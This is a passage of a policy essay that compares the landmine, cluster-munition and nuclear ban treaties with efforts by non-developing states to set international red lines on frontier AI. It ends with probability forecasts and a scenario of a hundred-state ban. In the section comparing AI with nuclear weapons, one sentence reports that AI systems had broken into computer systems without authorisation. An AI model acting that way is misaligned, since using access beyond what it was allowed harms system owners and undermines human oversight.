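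| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Very high | All nine nuclear-armed states | Survivors of 1945 and of nuclear tests | Possible in principle, but with no agreed inspectors | UN conference with voting | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

Whether outsiders follow a weapons ban seems to depend most on the military value of what they would give up. Great powers accepted or followed rules that required them to give up little, and refused or abandoned those that got in the way of a war they were fighting or planning. The two nuclear-free zones are the best evidence for this, because they involve the same weapon and the same five powers and differ much only in what they require of those powers. The landmine record also supports it, since Finland and Poland stayed in the treaty until they came to see an invasion as a serious possibility.

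Visible victims helped to create the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but they aren't essential. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, was agreed without them. Victims aren't enough either, since the survivors of Hiroshima haven't persuaded any nuclear-armed state to join the nuclear ban. Verification seems less important than the ban's critics suggest, because countries destroyed 55 million mines without an inspectorate. However, a few hidden warheads might change the outcome of a war, which a few hidden mines wouldn't.

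A majority can finish a treaty by voting, whereas the consensus rule let two states strip the Geneva mandate of its substance. Consensus can still produce a ban, as it did in 1995, when CCW members agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people. The United States, Russia and China all later joined. No army had fielded such lasers on any scale, so the ban took away nothing that armies relied on. Supporters of early action on autonomous weapons often cite this precedent, but it may be too late to follow it because drones are already so important in Ukraine.

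This comparison doesn't prove much. If each of the table's five features could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table has only six cases. Many other explanations would fit those six cases equally well. The cases also aren't independent, because the same governments and many of the same campaigners worked on mines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban, and they learned from one attempt to the next. They also chose which weapons to target, and probably started with those that looked easiest to ban.

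To test whether armies give up only unimportant weapons, one has to look at what officers said about a weapon before the decision. If its value is judged afterward, any abandoned weapon can be called unimportant, and the explanation can't fail. In the 1990s, American commanders insisted that they needed mines in Korea, yet the United States still accepted limits everywhere else. That is some evidence for Bower, because a purely military account would have predicted fewer concessions.

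A General Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons would test the importance of military value better than any of these cases. Armies already value these weapons highly, and the main producers would stay outside the treaty. If those producers still changed how they used the weapons, military value would explain less than it now seems to.

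## What the record predicts for AI red lines

Countries without frontier AI developers are now roughly where countries without nuclear weapons were in 2013. Many of their leaders say the danger concerns everyone, and some have asked for an international body, but nobody has begun to negotiate a treaty that limits frontier AI. The nuclear record suggests that these countries will gather support easily but struggle to change what the United States and China do. AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could help them, mainly in that its developers are companies that want customers abroad.

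### What outsiders have asked for

In September 2025, as leaders gathered at the United Nations, three research and advocacy groups published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories urged governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and properly enforced. At the launch, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

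The organisers left scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. They endorsed none themselves but gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts. Austria's 2014 pledge was similarly open, which helped it collect signatures. This openness has the same drawback in both cases, since two people who support "red lines" may want different ones.

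By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* had called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to adopt red lines, and neither country had done so.

The closest substitute is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is a modest claim that other governments have standing, since they would at least get a meeting when a developer crossed a threshold. But the leaders named no thresholds, and asking states to "explore creating" an institution commits them to very little.

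Twelve of the 20 signatories are umbrella states (Australia and eleven NATO members), while three, Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa, belong to the nuclear ban treaty. Most American allies stayed out of the campaign on nuclear weapons, but several of them are leading the one on AI, at least while it involves no binding commitments.

Poorer countries have somewhat different priorities. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*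 (2026) reports that participants wanted both human control of frontier models and shared regional pools of AI chips. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider that choice critical.

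The UN also has two standing bodies on AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss policy. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. Neither can set a red line, but they can give states that don't develop AI themselves an account of the risks that doesn't come from a developer.

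Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that governments already have a roadmap. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also asked for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). He then wrote to governments and developers to warn of "irreversible change" (Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, 2026).

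### Treaties against superintelligence

Some researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². At least one public model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1, had used about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also make some AI research illegal.

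The United States and China would run this treaty through an executive council, which could later admit states with particular influence over AI development. For everyone else, it would look a lot like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with limits on all members and a few states controlling changes. In an important improvement on the NPT, inspectors would also check the United States and China.

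Other campaigners would begin with the middle powers, countries such as Canada or Germany that are rich but don't lead in AI. These countries would agree not to build superintelligence, then use trade to press the United States and China to join. By contrast, a memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that such countries pool chips, energy, data and talent to build competitive frontier models themselves. It warns that they will otherwise have to depend on foreign AI or fall behind.

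The two plans would be hard to combine. Countries that built their own frontier models would have more influence over any agreement and more to lose from a strict one. India, once a leading critic of the NPT's two classes of state, now has an arsenal it shows no sign of giving up.

### AI in nuclear command

Anduiza reports that Latin American governments are trying to keep AI out of the systems that nuclear-armed states use to detect attacks and pass on orders. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risk of using AI in these systems by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum shortly before the ban treaty's review conference warned that AI could leave leaders less time to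 defuse a crisis. On 4 December 2026 the treaty's 75 members warned that AI in command, communication and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", as the Associated Press reports, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

Several nuclear-armed states already accept part of this. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. They gave up little by promising this, because none of them had announced plans to let software launch a missile. The ban treaty's members want more because they also worry about AI in early warning, where armed forces may find it useful. The nuclear-armed states may also dislike taking instructions on the subject from the General Assembly. The votes can't show which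 reason mattered more.

### What the leaders discuss among themselves

AI executives talk more openly about the danger of their products than nuclear-armed governments do about the danger of their weapons. On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN that badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both companies have called for an international body. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown.

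The American government disagrees. In his speech to the General Assembly the day before the two executives spoke, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration on AI safety. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise to develop common methods for evaluating models, share information about serious incidents and build ways to shut models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French group that helped organise the Global Call, said the declaration lacked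 teeth.

Developers have since discussed limits of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game.

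Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in November. The US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

None of these discussions gives states that do not develop AI a role in setting thresholds. Companies are choosing the tests that would restrict them, much as the five recognised nuclear powers decide how and when to disarm.

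### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

States without nuclear weapons claimed a say over them because the weapons could harm people who had no part in the decision to use them. This argument applies well to AI. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, and the leaders who signed the September call noted that AI systems had already broken into real-world computer systems without authorisation. But countries can protect themselves from many ordinary AI harms by securing their networks or refusing to license a product, whereas they have no similar way to keep out nuclear fallout. The argument therefore supports a say over a few catastrophic thresholds better than a say over AI in general.

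Control over frontier AI is about as concentrated as control over nuclear weapons, but easier to lose. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, and others soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to overtake them. So if the two countries wanted a lasting limit, they would need everybody else to accept it, just as the superpowers needed other states to accept theirs in 1968.

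That gives other states something to bargain with, but they could lose it, as happened with the NPT. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, giving up their best chance to demand more disarmament. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke's main concern is ending the limits safely, but a fixed term would also let non-developing states renegotiate. However, developers might spend the term preparing to race as soon as it ended.

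Far more countries depend on foreign AI than on foreign nuclear weapons. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finnish foreign minister Valtonen urged Europeans to ask who controls their computing power and what happens if they lose access to it. Anthropic's customers found out in June 2026, after an order from the Commerce Department in Washington made the company withdraw its strongest models. Anthropic had no way to obey except to switch them off for all users. A threat to cut off a model would be quicker to carry out and easier to believe than Washington's reported threat to Sweden over the nuclear ban, which was probably a bluff.

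Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to survivors, test victims and simulations of fallout, while campaigners for AI red lines have incidents, laboratory tests and forecasts, but no catastrophe. However, the people who build AI agree with much of what these campaigners say. The campaigners may also get better data, because the Paris signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, whereas nuclear-armed states keep most of their war plans secret. How useful the published results are will depend largely on what the companies consider sensitive.

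A limit on the computing power used to train AI is easier to verify than a limit on capability. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can use a gigawatt of electricity, which are hard to hide, while a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. But a limit on computing power goes out of date as training methods improve. If developers could get the same results with a third of the computing power each year, then after three years a training run just under the limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much. Governments would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year to keep the same models out of reach.

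Treaties are slow compared with AI development. The nuclear ban took effect 128 months after the NPT conference first expressed its concern in 2010. That is about 18 times the American lead over China, which Finke put at about seven months and which has probably shrunk since. Governments can move faster, as they did when they signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months after Canada's invitation in October 1996, but even that is a long time in AI.

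The biggest difference is that AI developers sell to companies and individuals all over the world, while a missile manufacturer sells to one government, which wants the missile whatever other countries think. The European Union already uses access to its market as leverage. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks, although most of its 27 members host no frontier developer. States without nuclear weapons never had similar leverage over nuclear arsenals. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris declaration when their own government did not, and a missile manufacturer seems unlikely to support the nuclear ban in the same way.

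### "The framework transfers; the leverage does not"

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, is less hopeful. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for the content of AI rules, namely red lines, declared thresholds, crisis channels, and verification where possible. But a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI needs data, algorithms, chips and talent that are spread across the world economy. Within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the manufacturer SMIC was making seven-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. A pause would require each government to hold back without being able to confirm that its rival was doing the same.

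He is right that trust is the main obstacle to a pause, but he overrates the leverage that non-nuclear states had over nuclear weapons. The NPT's compulsory inspections cover only states that promised not to build a bomb, and non-nuclear states have never been able to enforce anything against an existing arsenal. They therefore had little leverage that could carry over to AI.

Some states that do not develop AI have more leverage over it than non-nuclear states had over nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in several other countries supply parts and materials. The success of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC shows that export controls can be evaded, but they may still have an effect. So far the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China at American urging, but it has not tried to use ASML's sales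 to restrain American developers. Trying would be risky for a Dutch government because the country relies heavily on the United States for its defence.

Amir thinks middle powers should work on limits that help each side whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. An army whose systems can escalate a war without permission endangers itself. Middle powers could draft neutral language for rules that Washington and Beijing would never accept from each other.

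That seems a sensible use of their time, but it applies to fewer limits than he suggests. The great powers hardly need help to adopt a limit that plainly serves everyone, and better wording won't persuade them to accept one they think would lose them a battle. In November the United States and Russia resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, so they evidently see some disadvantage in such rules. The method should work best for limits that both sides would accept but neither wants to propose first.

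### Eight predictions

The percentages below are judgements, and readers who weigh the cases differently will reach different ones.

| Prediction | Basis in the record | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, at least 100 states will sign or vote for a UN text that calls for AI red lines | Support for the humanitarian statement grew from 16 states to 159 in three years | 85% | No such text gets 100 signatures or votes |
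| By the end of 2030, neither the United States nor China will have joined a frontier AI treaty that others wrote without giving them a veto | Both stayed out of the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons | 95% | Either country ratifies one |
| UN talks that require consensus will not produce a binding limit on frontier models by the end of 2030 | Deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, weak texts at NPT conferences | 90% | They produce one |
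| The first binding limit that both countries accept will cover something neither planned to do, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | The five powers accepted Latin America's nuclear-free zone and refused Southeast Asia's | 80% | Their first binding limit stops a model or weapon that one of them was building |
| If other states ban a class of models, fewer than half of NATO's 32 members will sign within a year | Only the Netherlands negotiated on the nuclear ban, and it voted no | 75% | Sixteen or more sign |
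| Developers will keep a banned model out of member countries but train and sell it elsewhere | No close nuclear precedent, and weak support from divestment | 65% | A leading developer drops the model worldwide because of the ban, or openly sells it to members |
| Non-developing states will get shared research, incident reports or computing power before a treaty of theirs limits a leading developer | The UN panel on nuclear war and the programme for test victims | 85% | The limit comes first |
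| Governments and developers will abandon costly limits when a rival pulls ahead | Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine | 75% | One of them keeps such a limit for a year after a rival has passed it |

The 95 per cent figure comes from a rough calculation. The United States and China could each have joined three bans that other states wrote, and they joined none, which makes six refusals. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate chances from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to these six cases. It gives a one-in-eight chance that either country, considered alone, would join the next ban, and a 22 per cent chance that at least one of them would. Other states probably have no better than a one-in-four chance of finishing such a treaty by 2030, so the chance that they finish it and at least one of the two countries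 joins is about 5 per cent, which leaves 95 per cent. The six refusals weren't independent, so this is only a guide.

The prediction about NATO is less certain because many NATO members signed the September call. Their leaders may fear AI more than they feared American nuclear weapons, and no American president has promised to defend them with AI, as presidents have with nuclear weapons. But signing the call did not require them to defy the United States, and the NATO members that signed the humanitarian statement in 2015 never joined the ban treaty.

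The prediction about developers has the weakest basis. Divestment is the closest nuclear parallel, and it didn't delay any weapons, partly because governments kept paying for them. AI developers have no guaranteed buyer for most of what they sell, so they could be much easier to influence.

A disaster could upset several of these predictions. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers and helped produce Latin America's nuclear-free zone within five years. A serious AI accident in the United States or China might similarly make their governments want limits they now reject. An accident that hurt only other countries would probably have less effect, judging by how little the victims of nuclear testing have been able to change.

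### A ban by a hundred states

Suppose that in January 2028 a hundred states vote to adopt a treaty that bans its members from training, hosting or using any AI model above a certain capability threshold. No model on sale that day is above the threshold. The United States and China have boycotted the talks, and the treaty will take effect once 50 states have ratified it.

A treaty on AI red lines would probably still bind nobody a year after its adoption. At the nuclear ban's pace, about 11 states would have ratified it by then, and it would take three and a half years to come into force. The Mine Ban Treaty needed only 40 ratifications and still took 15 months from signing. Until the AI treaty came into force, signatories would only have to avoid defeating its purpose. Because AI changes so quickly, the drafters should get around this delay by letting states apply the treaty provisionally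 from the day they sign.

Assume they do, and that all hundred states sign at once. The treaty would then bind those governments and, through their laws, the companies, universities and data centres on their territory. An American company could not run a banned model in a member's data centre, but it could still run it in Texas. The members would probably include much of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, along with Austria, Ireland and perhaps a few NATO countries. Most American allies would stay away, and so would some countries that host large data centres or hope to, even where their leaders signed the September call, as the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates did.

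An American developer might cross the threshold in the spring, and a Chinese one a few months later. Their response would depend on how the members had written the rule. If it only keeps banned models out of member countries, a developer can comply cheaply by selling an older version there, and it would lose few customers because its rivals would have to do the same. It would keep training the new model and sell it everywhere else.

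The members could write a harsher rule and exclude every product of any company that builds a banned model anywhere. The developer then has to choose between losing the members' business and giving up the new model. Let *s* be the members' share of its revenue, and *d* the share of its other customers who would move to a rival if it gave up the model. Losing the members costs it *s*, and giving up the model costs it (1 − *s*) × *d*. It does better to give up the model if

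*s* > (1 − *s*) × *d*

The members need to supply more than a fifth of the developer's revenue if a quarter of the other customers would leave, and more than a third if half would. For a treaty that works through customers, the size of the members' markets matters more than their number. A hundred mostly poorer countries might well fall short of either threshold, but the European Union and Japan could change the result by joining.

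The harsher rule would also hurt its own members. If every leading developer refused to comply, member countries would lose the AI services that their businesses and hospitals had come to rely on. The US government could impose tariffs on them or forbid American companies to comply. A Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download might earn nothing in member countries anyway, so exclusion would not hurt it, and people there could still run its models illegally on their own computers.

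By January 2029, the world would probably have as many powerful models as it would have had without the treaty, though customers in member countries would have somewhat older ones. American diplomats would have written some letters, and a few developers might have changed their release plans or published more about their tests. The members would also face an awkward decision about whether to stay in the treaty. Other countries would have used the banned models for months, perhaps without any disaster, and companies in the member states would be complaining that they had fallen behind. Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty when it decided that staying was too dangerous. Some members of an AI ban could reach the same conclusion within a year or two, even if the treaty's assessment of the risk was correct.
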